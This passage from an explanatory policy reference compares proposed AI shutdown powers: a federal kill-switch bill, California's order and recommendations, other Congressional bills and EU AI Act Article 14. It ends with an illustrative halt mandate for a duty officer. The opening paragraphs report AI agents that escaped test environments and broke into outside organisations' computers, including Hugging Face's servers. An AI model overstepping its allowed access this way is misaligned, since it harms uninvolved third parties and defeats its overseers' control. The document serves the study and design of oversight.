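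But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI said its incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", in a blog post quoted by Roll Call. Congressman Ted Lieu's office cites the OpenAI attack as a reason for the bill and says the bill addresses it, but the bill's text makes the second claim doubtful.

One could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment" and OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's servers. This reading fits the sponsors' intentions. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could say that an evaluation with fixed tasks and a scorer is structured wherever its agents end up. An unreleased model may also fall outside the bill, because a covered company is one that makes "such technology" available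 to others. OpenAI's attack involved both an unreleased model and an existing one.

The June halt is also hard to fit into the bill, although Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind it. The Commerce Department acted on a report that researchers had found a way around some safeguards. Their work sounds more like testing than an incident the bill covers, and it is unclear whether either model had pursued a goal of its own.

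Congress could fix the exclusion by adding one sentence stating that it does not apply once a test affects a person or system that has not agreed to take part. Misbehaviour deliberately provoked inside a sandbox would remain exempt, but the attack on Hugging Face would not.

An order would still have come too late to stop that attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it until a week after it ended. A covered company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so a government halt will usually depend on the company noticing the problem and acting first.

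### California's order and recommendations

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that revived part of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order, N-9-26, gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). It did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Four outside advisers from universities and the technology industry helped with the work. One idea under consideration was to place independent experts inside AI companies to check their safety evaluations (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

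The recommendations appeared on 18 November, two days after the deadline. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and independent testers would examine the models during training and development as well as after release. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

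Testing at every stage might have led someone outside OpenAI to ask whether its sandboxes worked. In this respect the recommendations go further than the federal bill, which provides for verifying a company's conduct mainly after an order. The recommendations are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. The legislation will have to specify what counts as an emergency, how long an order lasts and who can end it.

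California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The text reproduced by CounselStack shortens this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and allows the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. The federal bill has no faster deadline for urgent cases and could usefully include this one. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, though an analysis published by the California State Assembly counts them from when the incident happens. Anthropic found one of its break-ins months after it happened, so a deadline counted from the incident would have passed before the company knew about the break-in.

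### Other bills in Congress and the European rule

Three larger proposals in Congress would also regulate the most advanced AI systems. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, so California could still adopt its own shutdown power.

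Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This reverses the usual default, since the model stays off until someone decides it may run. Prior approval would help less with an agent that passes inspection and fails six months later, when the power to block a model would matter more. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes a blocking power but sets no binding federal safety standards.

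The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, most directly addresses the problems in the 2026 incidents. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see an alert like the one on 27 June. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a company deciding whether to halt would have to count some of the harm to outsiders as its own loss. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

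Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override a system's output, interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article covers the overseer's role in more detail than the American proposals do, but it doesn't specify when to stop a system or who may restart it.

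The Act originally set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules.

| Measure | Power or duty to halt | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a halt after a covered incident | In a House committee in mid-September 2026, according to Hall |
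| California's recommendations | The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Published 18 November 2026; the legislature has yet to act |
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block dangerous models | Not law as of 4 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | The same, and advanced models would need approval before release | Not law as of 4 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | The same, with government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft as of 4 December 2026 |
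| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must make high-risk systems interruptible | Law, with the application date subject to the proposed delay |

### A mandate for a company that runs agents

None of these measures would specify what the engineer with the vanishing customer records may do on Saturday night, so her company has to write that rule itself. The mandate below is this reference's own illustration, and no company or regulator has adopted it. It adapts Kranz's sentence by narrowing "any actions" to halting and replacing the crew and the mission with the people an agent might harm.

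> The duty officer may take any action necessary to halt the company's AI agents, including agents under test, to protect people inside or outside the company from serious harm. She must pause an agent when a listed trigger occurs, and may otherwise halt one when the evidence suggests that letting it run would do more harm than stopping it. She must choose the least disruptive halt that will remove the danger, confirm that it has worked, save the agent's records and inform the head of operations within one hour. After 24 hours the decision passes to a reviewer who does not manage the agent's work. The reviewer must approve a restart or extend the halt in writing for no more than a week at a time. The reviewer must also examine every halt and a sample of the alarms that did not lead to one, judging each decision on what the duty officer knew at the time. The company may not punish a halt made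 in good faith. The duty officer may restart an agent that she paused because of a false alarm, but only the reviewer may restart any other, after recording what has changed and what risk remains.

Under this mandate, the engineer could pause the agent as soon as she saw ten times the expected number of deletions, if the company had listed that as a trigger. She could not take the customer database offline, because the mandate covers only agents. If the agent ran on another firm's servers, she might still need that firm's help to pause it.
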